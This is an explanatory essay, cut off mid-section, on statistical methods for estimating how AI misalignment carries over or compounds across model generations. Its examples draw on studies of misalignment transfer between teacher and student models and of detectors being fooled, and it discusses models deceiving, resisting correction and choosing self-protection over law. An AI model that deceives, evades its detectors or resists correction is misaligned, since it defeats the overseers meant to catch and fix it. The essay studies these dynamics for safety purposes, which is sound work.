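# Estimating succession maps that change as training recipes change across AI generations

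## What a succession map is and how a new training recipe can change it

A succession map is a rule that takes the misalignment of one AI model and gives the misalignment of the next. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, such as deceiving users, resisting correction or cheating on a task. The rule matters because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of a hundred and helps to write the code, produce the training data and grade the answers for the next model. That rare misbehaviour may shrink or compound over many generations.

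Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* allows for both outcomes. It describes a future in which AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. Those systems might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to halt development if they could not. Alternatively, today's rare misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic conceded that people may be unable to build and verify the tools that would show which trend they are on. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, also spoke of the need for such tools in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. The loop was not yet fully automated when the essay came out, but Anthropic's Claude models were already writing more than 80% of the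 code merged into the company's codebase.

Telling the two trends apart is an estimation problem, and it needs some definitions.

### The constant map

A generation is one model in a line of successors. A training recipe is the data, architecture and post-training methods that developers use to make one generation (post-training is the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). Alignment error, $x_t$, measures how far generation $t$ departs from intended behaviour, on a fixed scale where 0 means no departure. It could be the percentage of test scenarios in which a model misbehaves, provided testers use the same scenarios for every generation.

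The simplest succession map is affine, which is to say a straight line:

$$x_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t$$

The slope $b$ is the share of a difference in predecessors' error that carries over to their successors. If two predecessors' errors differ by 10 points and $b$ is 0.5, their successors' errors differ by 5 points. The intercept $a$ is the error that a recipe adds regardless of the predecessor, so even a flawless predecessor would have a successor with error $a$.

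Take $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$ and a first generation with an error of 20. The next generation has 4 + 10 = 14, the one after that 4 + 7 = 11, and the next 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. The improvements get smaller because the sequence is closing in on 8, the fixed point, where the map returns the number it started from (4 + 4 = 8). In general the fixed point is $x^* = a/(1-b)$, and subtracting it from both sides of the map gives

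$$x_t - x^* = b^t\,(x_0 - x^*)$$

In the example the distance from 8 goes 12, 6, 3, 1.5. Whenever the slope lies between −1 and 1 the distance shrinks in this way, and the name for that case is contraction. (Other maps, including ones that change at every step, can produce the same four numbers, which causes trouble for anyone working backwards from data.)

Even when a map contracts and misalignment starts out rare, the error can grow. If the same map starts at 2 instead of 20, the error rises to 5, 6.5, 7.25, and on towards 8, four times its starting value. Compounding without a limit requires a slope above 1. With $b = 1.5$ and no intercept, an error of 2 becomes 3, then 4.5, then 6.75, and keeps growing until it nears the top of the scale, where a straight line can no longer describe it. In practice, we therefore need to know whether the slope is below 1 and, if it is, how high the fixed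 point lies.

The published model most similar to this map is a model of AI oversight from the research group EleutherAI. It divides the AI labour that produces future AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative share. A leakage rate, at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, acts much like an intercept, and a self-propagation rate acts much like a slope, though the full equations are not linear. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. It settles at the same level from a different starting share, as in the simpler example that starts at 2. The simulations also support Anthropic's worry that trends are hard to tell apart, because every good path had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. The model holds the leakage and self-propagation rates constant, which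 EleutherAI lists as a limitation.

Real data add two kinds of noise. Process noise is chance variation in how a successor turns out, given the same recipe and the same predecessor. Measurement noise is chance variation in the test that scores it. If bad luck in training makes one generation 4 points worse, a slope of 0.5 means the next generation will be 2 points worse and the one after that 1 point worse. If a test reads 4 points too high, the error doesn't affect the successor.

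### What a new recipe can change

Real developers rarely use the same recipe twice. With a subscript for the recipe that makes the next generation, the map becomes

$$x_{t+1} = a_t + b_t\,x_t + \text{process noise}$$

and a new recipe can alter the intercept, the slope or the size of the noise.

The simplest way to change the intercept is to change the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a large set of scenarios. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate rose to 51% when synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made up roughly 1% of the training text, and fell to 9% when the same quantity of documents showed AIs behaving well instead. None of these models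 had a predecessor in the sense used here, so the differences come from the recipe.

The extra misalignment documents did harm only on questions that the synthetic documents covered. After identical post-training, the model with those documents misbehaved less than the baseline, while the model with the good documents kept its advantage. An intercept is therefore a property of the whole recipe, and one cannot calculate it by adding up the effects of the ingredients.

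Even new data that has nothing to do with AI or harm can make a model more harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on general-purpose questions and answers that omitted safety topics, and both models then complied with substantially more harmful requests. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, its harmfulness stayed much lower. The difference may reflect an intercept that comes with unfamiliar data, but a single starting model gives only one point on the map, which isn't enough to determine an intercept or a slope.

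To estimate a slope, one has to vary the predecessor, or at least know where the successor would have ended up without a bad one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made a misaligned copy of an aligned Llama model and used it to teach a student that started from the aligned original. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original did so 6.7% of the time. The student's rate reached 57.6% when it was trained on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts on a broad range of topics, but only 25.6% when the prompts were maths problems.

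We can estimate a rough slope by assuming that a teacher as good as the original would have left the student at 6.7%. This assumption is reasonable because aligned teachers in the same paper brought misaligned students back close to the original level. Of the 76.6 points between the two teachers, the student then inherited 50.9 with broad prompts, a slope of about 0.66, and 18.9 with maths problems, a slope of about 0.25. Training the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, instead of just imitating its answers, raised the broad-prompt figure to 71.5%, a slope of about 0.85. These slopes are rough estimates, not results from the paper, but they show how much inheritance can change while the teacher stays the same.

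Even a technical training setting can change a succession map. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how a harmless trait, such as a fondness for wolves, passes from a teacher model to a student model through lists of numbers alone. They used LoRA, a training method that adjusts small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged. The "rank" of these matrices sets how much they can learn. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals after training at rank 32, 22.0% after training at rank 256, and 8.9% without the training. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their slopes may not hold for a developer who trains every weight.

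Recipes also differ in how much their results depend on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that set things like the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. When they tested a single unchanged model five times, with some randomness in how it generated answers, its score also varied. This variation was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the models they came from, so a recipe can also change the measurement noise.

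Process noise can easily be the larger of the two. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on language-model reasoning, found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report as their error bar. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give the most direct figures for safety in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They measured how often adversarial prompts succeeded against 150 small models, and attributed 49% of the variance to the data recipe, 32% to chance in pretraining and 19% to chance in post-training. The intervals around those shares are wide (12% to 70% for the recipe), but a good deal of the difference between models trained on different recipes is clearly due to chance.

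### Stability when the map changes

With a constant map, one slope settles whether differences die out. With a changing map, what counts is the product of the slopes. Suppose two lines of models start with errors $d_0$ apart and then go through the same recipes with the same luck. The intercepts and the noise cancel, and after $n$ generations the gap is

$$d_n = b_{n-1} \cdots b_1\, b_0\, d_0$$

Suppose the slopes alternate between 0.5 and 1.5. Every two generations multiply the gap by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so it fades over time, even though the slopes' ordinary average is 1 and half of the recipes amplify inherited error. A gap of 10 points goes to 5, then 7.5, then 3.75, and is about 2.4 points after ten generations.

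Brandt proved the general result in 1986, and applied mathematicians still rely on it, for example in *Stationary Solution of p-Order Cloud Model via Stochastic Recurrence Equation* (2025). If the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value is negative (it is about −0.14 for the alternating slopes) and very large intercepts are rare enough, the error settles into the same long-run distribution from any starting point. The long-run error is a sum of all past intercepts, each multiplied by the slopes of the recipes that came later. The theorem also requires the slopes and intercepts to come from a process whose statistics stay the same over time. This is a strong assumption for AI development, where next year's recipes may be unlike any in the record.

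Stability also does not guarantee low error. With the alternating slopes and the old intercept of 4, the lines of models converge to a cycle between 24 and 40, far above the 8 in the constant example.

When alignment error has several parts, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the slope is a matrix, because one fault in a predecessor can produce a different fault in its successor. The corresponding condition in *Tail probabilities for infinite series of regularly varying random vectors* is that the long-run growth rate of the product of the matrices, known as the top Lyapunov exponent, must be negative. The product matters even more here than with single numbers, as an invented example shows. Recipe A turns each point of inherited sycophancy into two points of deception and erases all other inherited error, while recipe B turns each point of inherited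 deception into two points of sycophancy and erases the rest. Using either recipe twice in a row removes all inherited error. Alternating them turns one point of sycophancy into two of deception and then four of sycophancy, a fourfold increase every two generations that testing each recipe on its own would miss.

### Released models as a proxy

Families of released models, such as successive versions of GPT or Claude, are only a proxy for estimating a succession map. People still make many of the decisions that shape each version, and a later release may be a smaller or cheaper model that isn't a descendant of the earlier one in any strong sense. More importantly, developers test each version and correct the faults they find before releasing the next. Newer versions often score better, as they did on 26 of 30 comparisons of undesirable traits in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*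 (2026), but an improved score reflects both what the new model inherited and what people repaired.

The mixture can hide a dangerous slope. Suppose that inheritance alone has a slope of 1.2, and that developers remove half of the resulting error before each release. The released models then follow

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,(a + 1.2\,x_t)$$

which has a slope of 0.6. The public record shows a contraction for as long as the repairs continue. If people step back from development, as they would in the automated future that Anthropic describes, and nothing replaces their repairs, the slope becomes 1.2 and errors start to compound. EleutherAI's model includes repairs of this kind, in the form of patched training data, filters and revised reward signals, and its results depend heavily on how fast they happen.

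Fitting a succession map to data requires an assumption about whether and how the map changes from one recipe to the next, and there are four main options. A constant map keeps one slope and one intercept for the whole line of models. A drifting map lets the slope and intercept change a little with each generation. A regime model holds the map fixed for several generations and then switches to a different one. A recipe-based model predicts the slope and intercept from measured features of the data, architecture and post-training.

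## The case for one constant map

Supporters of a constant map can accept that recipes differ. Their case requires only that model families are short, and that estimating a new map for every recipe may therefore produce worse forecasts than treating the differences between recipes as noise.

### Fitting one line to a short history

A family of $G$ generations gives $G - 1$ transitions, each of them a pair: the predecessor's alignment error and the successor's. Pooling means putting all the pairs on one graph and drawing a single straight line through them. Least squares, the standard way to choose the line, minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With $\bar{x}$ for the predecessors' average error and $\bar{y}$ for the successors', the estimates are

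$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+1} - \bar{y})}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad \hat{a} = \bar{y} - \hat{b}\,\bar{x}$$

The residuals give an estimate of the noise variance. For the series 20, 14, 11, 9.5, the pairs (20, 14), (14, 11) and (11, 9.5) lie exactly on a line, so the formulas return the slope of 0.5 and the intercept of 4 that generated the series.

That makes three unknowns: the slope, the intercept and the noise variance. A family of six models has five transitions to estimate them from. If the map changed once, we would have to estimate two slopes, two intercepts and the date of the change. If every transition had its own map, there would be ten coefficients and only five points. Economists have faced the same shortage, and Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, advise using at least two to three observations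 for every unknown parameter. Counting only slopes and intercepts, one line needs four to six transitions and two separate lines need eight to twelve, so six models are barely enough for one line.

### Why old recipes can improve a forecast

Suppose the developers switched recipes after the second of those five transitions, and we want to forecast the seventh model. Pesaran and Timmermann showed that discarding data from before such a change can make a forecast worse, even though the old map no longer applies. The two old transitions bias the estimate towards the old map, but they also reduce its variance, and when there are few new observations, the reduction in variance can matter more than the bias.

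They derived an exact formula for a simple case, in which the line has no intercept and only the slope changes, from $b_1$ to $b_2$. Let $v_1$ be the number of old observations in the estimate, $v_2$ the number of new ones and $v$ their total. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the predictor (here the predecessor's error, measured from a known average) and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The expected squared error of the forecast is

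$$\sigma^2 \;+\; \omega^2 (b_1 - b_2)^2\, \frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)} \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{v-2}$$

The $\sigma^2$ at the front is random variation that nobody can forecast. The middle term is the squared bias from the old data, which vanishes when $v_1 = 0$, and the last term is the error added by estimating a slope from few observations.

If the predecessors' errors and the noise both have variance 1, a forecast from the three new transitions alone has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. If the slope changed by 0.5, a forecast that also uses the two old transitions has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.06 + 0.33 = 1.39. Pooling is worse only if the slope changed by more than about 1.7, which is more than the difference between a recipe that wipes out inherited error and one that amplifies it by half. The threshold falls to about 0.85 if the predecessors' errors have twice the standard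 deviation of the noise, because they are then more informative about the slope. With equal variances but twenty transitions on each side of the change, the threshold is only 0.33.

These thresholds apply an economic formula to AI generations, and they overstate the case for pooling. The derivation assumes that the predictor is independent of all past and future noise. In a succession map, the predictor is the previous generation's error, which depends partly on past noise. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that their assumption will often fail in practice, and they use simulations for the harder cases. They generally advise keeping more of the old data when the change is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the noise has grown since.

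The simulations gave weaker support for pooling. They used series of 100 to 200 observations, in which each value depended partly on the one before. Pooling all the observations gave the worst forecasts of any method compared when the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the best when nothing changed, and generally the best when only the size of the noise changed. The date of the change was also hard to estimate. For one small change at observation 25 of 100, the average estimate was observation 16, and the methods that did best in that case averaged forecasts over many possible starting points without dating the change. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) proposed another compromise, which keeps every observation but gives each stretch between breaks its own weight.

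None of these simulations uses a history nearly as short as five transitions, where pooling helps most and methods that depend on dating a change have the least data. The more serious doubt is about which part of the map changes. Pesaran and Timmermann's earlier paper, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (2003), proved that forecasts of a series that depends on its own past remain right on average after the slope changes, provided that the noise is symmetric and the long-run mean stays the same. For a succession map, the long-run mean is the fixed point, and there is no reason to expect new recipes to leave it unchanged. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, a small change to the training text sharply reduced misaligned choices, and that kind of change shifts the level of the whole series.

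### AI models with constant coefficients

Theoretical work on alignment over time often uses constant coefficients. EleutherAI's model of AI oversight does, and two other papers from 2026 derive long-run levels of misalignment in much the same way.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring AI systems that repeatedly revise their own work, use a recurrence that is almost exactly a constant succession map:

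$$E[\Delta_{c+1}] \approx L\,E[\Delta_c] + L\mu$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the drift from the starting point after $c$ cycles of improvement, $\mu$ is the expected gain in quality per cycle, and $L$ is a constant that links changes in quality to drift. If $0 \le L < 1$, expected drift approaches $L\mu/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, it settles at 0.1. The corresponding succession map has slope $L$ and intercept $L\mu$. It is more restrictive than an ordinary constant map because $L$ controls both how much drift carries over and how much each cycle adds.

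The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered, the researchers' software scored the answer, and a new prompt asked the model to improve it. A "goal drift index" measured how much each answer differed from the first in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. The index rose and then levelled off within three to five cycles, at around 0.35 for coding and mathematics and slightly higher for truthful question answering.

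A contraction would produce a plateau, but this one doesn't fit the recurrence well. If drift covers 90% of the distance to its limit within five cycles, $L$ can be at most about 0.63, which puts the limit at no more than 1.7 times $\mu$. Quality rose by 0.088 on average over the whole run. Even if it had risen by that much in every cycle, the limit would be about 0.15, less than half the observed level. (This is a rough check, not a calculation from the paper.) One possible reason is that the index picks up ordinary differences between successive drafts, which would give it a floor unrelated to quality gains.

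Sahoo and colleagues never estimated $L$ or tested whether it stays constant. Their experiments could not have shown whether a new recipe changes it, because the same model, with the same weights, revised its answers throughout, and there were no successor models. Drift was flat or falling in 121 tasks and rising in 68. The index measures change from the first answer, so correcting a mistake can count as drift just as making a new one can.

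The other paper is a work of economic theory. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the alignment of AI agents as something that people have to maintain. They write $\tau$ for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, $T$ for the human time that goes into steering and checking AI, and $\Delta m$ for the "measurability gap", the extent to which the work that AI can do cheaply exceeds the work that people can afford to verify. When the gap is positive,

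$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = (1-\tau)\,T - \tau\,\eta\,\Delta m$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the gap causes drift. If $T$ and $\Delta m$ stay constant, alignment converges to $T/(T + \eta\,\Delta m)$ from any starting point. If people stop checking altogether, it decays to zero.

The equation describes AI agents in general in continuous time, but it is easily converted to a succession map. If alignment error is $x = 1 - \tau$ and one generation lasts one unit of time, the result is a constant map with slope $e^{-(T + \eta\,\Delta m)}$ and fixed point $\eta\,\Delta m/(T + \eta\,\Delta m)$. With $\eta = 1$, $T = 0.5$ and $\Delta m = 0.4$, the slope is 0.41 and the fixed point is 0.44. Changing $T$ to 0.1 and $\Delta m$ to 0.8 leaves the slope at 0.41 but raises the fixed point to 0.89. Inherited differences fade equally fast in both cases, but alignment error settles at about twice the level in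 the second.

Catalini and colleagues do not expect the constant case to last. They argue that computing power will keep widening the gap, and they plot how alignment declines if oversight stays low as it widens. They use the constant solution to find where alignment is heading at any given moment. They do not fit the equation to data, so neither this paper nor *SAHOO* offers evidence that real coefficients stay constant.

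### Why short histories make the slope look too low

Even if the map really is constant, the pooled slope has a known fault. With an intercept in the regression and $n$ transitions, its average error is approximately

$$E[\hat{b}] - b \approx -\frac{1 + 3b}{n}$$

a result that goes back to work by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope in 1954. The bias arises because least squares compares each generation with the average of the same short series. A run of bad generations pulls the average up towards itself, so the series appears to return to its average faster than it really does.

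At five transitions, the formula implies that true slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 will give average estimates of about −0.12, 0 and 0.12. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out terms that shrink with the square of $n$, which may still be sizeable at $n = 5$, and assumes that the series has already settled around its fixed point. The slope is easier to estimate when a family starts far from that point, which is why the noiseless series 20, 14, 11, 9.5 gave exactly the right answer from three transitions. For a real family, it would be safer to simulate short histories with known slopes and compare the least-squares estimates with those slopes. There is no single standard remedy. *Lag-one autocorrelation in short series* (Solanas, Manolov and Sierra, 2010) reviews nine estimators and proposes a tenth.

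The direction of the bias matters for safety. In their 2003 paper, Pesaran and Timmermann showed that an underestimated slope makes forecasts too low when the latest value is above the long-run mean. So after an unusually misaligned generation, a pooled fit will tend to predict that alignment recovers faster than it does. The fit may also indicate a strong contraction, with a slope well below 1, when the true slope is close to 1.

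### Why a change of recipe makes the slope look too high

The main objection to pooling is that it can mistake a new recipe for strong inheritance. Consider two recipes that both have a slope of 0.2. The old one has an intercept of 8 and a fixed point of 10, and the new one has an intercept of 24 and a fixed point of 30. There is no noise of any kind. The first three generations sit at 10, and then the developers switch:

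| Transition | Recipe | Predecessor's error | Successor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | old | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | new | 10 | 26 |
| 4 | new | 26 | 29.2 |
| 5 | new | 29.2 | 29.84 |

The predecessors average 17.04 and the successors 21.008. In the formula for $\hat{b}$, the cross-products sum to 300.6 and the squares sum to 376.8, so the pooled slope is 300.6/376.8 = 0.80, four times the true value. The intercept is 7.4, and the implied fixed point is 7.4/(1 − 0.80), or about 37, a level that neither recipe would reach from this history. The fit also gives process noise with a standard deviation of about 7.6, although the series contains none.

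Low predecessors mostly have low successors because both came from the old recipe, and high predecessors have high successors because both came from the new one. Least squares can't distinguish this effect of the recipe change from inheritance.

The pooled line is quite good for forecasting one generation ahead but badly wrong as a guide to intervention. It forecasts an error of 31.2 for the seventh generation, and the true value is 29.97. But if the developers removed 10 points of error from the current model, the pooled slope implies that 8 of those points would carry over to the next generation and about 5 would remain after three. In fact, 2 would carry over, and almost nothing would remain after three generations. A developer who trusted the pooled fit would put far too much effort into repairing the predecessor and too little into the recipe.

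Macroeconomists had a dispute over the same confusion. Many believed that output and similar series had a "unit root", which in our terms is a slope of exactly 1, so that shocks never fade. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests cannot rule out a unit root when a series actually fluctuates temporarily around a trend that shifted once. After allowing for one sudden drop in level at the 1929 crash, he could reject the unit root with high confidence for 11 of the 14 American series in a well-known data set, so shocks had seemed permanent largely because of that one event.

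Perron also showed that more data do not solve the problem, and the same is true in the two-recipe example. With process noise that has a standard deviation of 5, the pooled slope settles at about 0.83 when each recipe runs for a very long time. Giving each recipe its own intercept but a shared slope does help. In the noiseless example, this recovers the slope of 0.2 and both intercepts exactly, but it adds one coefficient and requires knowing when the recipe changed. Perron took his break dates from history, and developers know when they change their own recipes, but outsiders may have to rely on statistical tests for breaks.

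The two biases therefore push the pooled slope in opposite directions, and either can be larger. With fixed points of 10 and 30 and the same process noise, ignoring the switch raises the long-run estimate from 0.2 to 0.83. With fixed points of 10 and 12, the estimate rises only to 0.23, a much smaller effect than the small-sample bias of roughly −0.32 at five transitions. We can't simply add the two effects, because the small-sample formula assumes that the map never changed. If six released models give a pooled slope of 0.5, the true slope could be 0.2 with a large shift between recipes, or close to 1 with no shift.

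## The case for a map that drifts gradually

A single line fitted to a whole family of models can't account for changes in recipe, while fitting a separate line to each generation leaves only one data point for estimating both slope and intercept. A drifting map is a compromise in which the slope and intercept can change at every step, but usually only a little. Older generations therefore still provide some information about the current map, though less as they age.

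Developers usually keep most of the previous recipe when they extend the training data, adjust the architecture or add a stage of post-training. If similar recipes have similar maps, neighbouring generations should have similar slopes and intercepts. The weak point is the assumption that similar recipes have similar maps, since the experiments by Tice and colleagues showed that an adjustment that looks incremental to developers can change the map substantially.

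Econometricians call this kind of model a time-varying-parameter model. No one seems to have published one fitted to an AI alignment history, so the AI calculations below use invented numbers.

### A simulation in which drift slows down

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a blog post by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), offers one mechanism for gradual change. Under its Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. "Drift" here means a change in the system's values, that is, in its alignment error. A drifting map is a change in the rule that produces the error, but the two occur together in the post's simulation.

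The simulation follows a population of 10,000 AI agents that all start out aligned. Each has a randomly chosen probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and is either detectable or undetectable if misaligned. At every step, some aligned agents become misaligned, developers remove the detectable misaligned agents, and new aligned agents replace them, with attributes copied from values in the current population.

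Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 reduced alignment about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This happened because selection removes the agents that drift fastest. After n steps, most of the agents that tend to drift within n steps are gone, so the average time the remaining agents take to drift grows linearly with the number of steps.

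We can rewrite this as a succession map, although Clymer and colleagues do not. Let $m_t$ be the misaligned share of the population after $t$ steps, and let $p_t$ be the fraction of the remaining aligned agents that become undetectably misaligned in the next step. Then

$$m_{t+1} = p_t + (1 - p_t)\,m_t$$

The intercept is $p_t$ and the slope is $1 - p_t$. As selection lowers $p_t$, the intercept falls towards 0 and the slope rises towards 1. If $p_t$ stayed at 0.1, 65% of the agents would be misaligned after ten steps. If it were instead 0.1 divided by the step number (0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on), only 26% would be misaligned after ten steps and 41% after a hundred. A constant map fitted to the first few steps would badly overstate later misalignment. But the fixed point is 1 at every step, so slower drift only postpones complete misalignment, unless some agents never drift.

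The result depends heavily on the starting population. In the first version, many agents had a drift probability close to zero. When Clymer and colleagues changed that distribution, drift slowed less quickly and more undetectable misalignment built up before it levelled off. A developer also makes only a few candidates for each generation of released models, so selection has far fewer to act on than in a population of 10,000.

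Another of their simulations shows how the test can drift. Training rewards a model for its capability and for the alignment that a detector reports, and occasionally nudges it very slightly towards misalignment. Each time the detector catches a problem, training corrects the model a little and also makes the detector a little less reliable. Misalignment accumulates until alignment falls to zero, while the detector's score stays perfect. Alignment does not fall to zero if fooling the detector also reduces the model's capability. A succession map fitted to the detector's readings would show improvement while the true error was rising.

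The evidence from real models is thin and mixed. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a general instruction-following dataset that neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment. They then tested it on emails that made it choose between respecting the law and protecting itself, and found little drift. GPT-4o mini drifted more in the same kind of experiment, but its misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two models.

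They themselves guessed that the hypothesis would turn out to be either inaccurate or unproblematic. It holds only if a model can be covertly misaligned in far more ways than it can be aligned, and if training can move a model from one condition to the other without hurting its performance. They knew of no tests of either claim. They also pointed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose written reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developers did not train it to be honest or harmless. A reader of the post objected that misalignment seems to grow with a model's capabilities, not with the amount of fine-tuning.

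It is also unclear which way a real map would drift. Selection and better detectors would slow the growth of misalignment, but Clymer and colleagues also expect future models to train for longer, accumulate longer memories and hide misalignment better, all of which could speed it up. An estimation model should therefore let the coefficients move in either direction.

### Updating a drifting slope

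The standard choice is a random walk. For the slope,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + v_t$$

where $v_t$ is a random change with mean 0 and variance $q$, the drift variance. If $q = 0$, the slope is constant. If $q = 0.01$, it typically moves by about 0.1 per generation, since 0.1 is the square root of 0.01. The intercept can follow a random walk of its own, but the arithmetic is simpler if we measure every generation's error from a known fixed point, which makes the intercept zero.

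A Kalman filter updates an estimate and its uncertainty whenever a new observation arrives. Suppose the slope estimated from earlier generations is 0.7, with a variance of 0.04. The latest predecessor has an error of 10, its successor has an error of 9, and the process noise has a variance of 4. For now, assume that the tests measure both errors exactly.

The update begins by allowing for drift since the last transition, which raises the variance of the slope to $P = 0.04 + q$. The old slope predicts an error of 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the successor, so the forecast is 2 points too low. Some of that gap may be noise and some may come from a wrong slope. The filter divides it according to the two variances:

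$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.7 + \frac{10P}{100P + 4} \times 2$$

With $q = 0$ (no drift), $P$ is 0.04, the fraction is 0.4/8 = 0.05, and the new slope is 0.80. With $q = 0.25$ (rapid drift), $P$ is 0.29, the fraction is 2.9/33 = 0.088, and the new slope is 0.88. The latest transition alone would give a slope of 9/10 = 0.9, so assuming rapid drift puts the estimate close to the newest data point, while assuming no drift leaves it halfway between the old slope and 0.9.

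The choice of $q$ has an even larger effect on what we should expect from the next recipe, because the slope can drift again before then:

| Drift variance $q$ | Typical change in slope per generation | New slope | Chance that the next slope exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 15% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 41% |

The last column assumes that the estimation errors and the changes in slope are normally distributed. From the same six or seven models, an analyst could conclude that amplification of inherited error is unlikely or that its probability is close to one half, depending only on a number the analyst supplies.

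The drift variance also determines how quickly old generations lose influence on the estimate. If predecessors' errors stayed near 10, then with $q = 0.01$ the latest transition would eventually receive 39% of the weight and the latest five about 92%. With $q = 0.25$, the latest transition alone would receive 88%. At the lower value, the estimate takes several generations to catch up after an abrupt change of recipe.

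Fixing the intercept at zero allows the same confusion as pooling. If the successor's extra 2 points came from training data that raised the fixed point, the estimated slope rises even though the true slope is still 0.7. Letting both coefficients drift removes the restriction, but then two changing coefficients must be estimated from a single transition, and how the change is split between them depends on two assumed drift variances.

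### Drift as a penalty on change

The same estimate has a simpler description. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, showed that a model with random-walk coefficients is equivalent to a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For a succession map with no intercept, one chooses the slopes that minimise

$$\sum_t (x_{t+1} - b_t x_t)^2 + \kappa \sum_t (b_t - b_{t-1})^2$$

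The left-hand sum measures how badly the slopes fit the data, and the right-hand sum measures how much they change. This becomes an ordinary ridge regression if we write each slope as the starting slope plus all the changes since then. The changes are then the coefficients, and the penalty shrinks them towards zero.

The penalty weight $\kappa$ is the noise variance divided by the drift variance. In the Kalman example, $q = 0.25$ corresponds to a penalty of 4/0.25 = 16, and $q = 0.01$ to a penalty of 400. An infinite penalty makes all the slopes equal, which gives the constant map. With no penalty, every generation gets whatever slope fits it perfectly, which gives a separate map for each recipe.

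Ito, Noda and Wada (2017) proved a closely related result in *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model*. For a class of models that includes the succession map, with the previous outcome as the predictor and an intercept that can also drift, they showed that a single regression on the whole history gives the same answer as a Kalman smoother, which, unlike a filter, also revises estimates for earlier dates. In the example with $q = 0.25$, the filter and the smoother both raise the latest slope to 0.88, but the smoother also raises the previous recipe's slope from 0.70 to 0.72, because a bad successor is slight evidence that the recipe before it was worse than it seemed.

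Written as a regression, the model has at least as many coefficients as observations. Goulet Coulombe notes that the ratio of coefficients to observations equals the number of predictors, so a map with a slope and an intercept has two unknowns for every transition. Only the penalty keeps such a model from fitting noise. However, a very strong penalty keeps the coefficients nearly constant however much the true map changed, so a finding of little change may only reflect the assumption that there was little.

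Goulet Coulombe recommends choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, fitting the model to the rest with several candidate penalties, and keeping the penalty that best predicts the hidden part. In simulations with 300 observations, the method recovered the true paths of the coefficients about as well as the usual Bayesian approach, and sometimes better. But a family of six models has only five transitions, so cross-validation would score each penalty on five forecast errors, and one generation's unlucky training run could determine which penalty is chosen.

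A simpler version lets some coefficients drift and holds the others constant. Goulet Coulombe mentions letting only the intercept drift, which seems a natural place to start with AI models because new training data can easily shift the level of misalignment. It would be the wrong choice if recipes also change how much a successor inherits, as the rough slopes from Askin and colleagues' experiments suggest they do.

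### Estimating the slope within a window

Andrews and Li (2024), in *Inference in a Stationary/Nonstationary Autoregressive Time-Varying-Parameter Model*, assume that the slope changes gradually along a smooth curve over time instead of following a random walk. To estimate the slope at a given date, they regress each value on the one before by ordinary least squares, using only observations in a window around that date. Choosing the window's width involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as deciding whether to keep data from old recipes.

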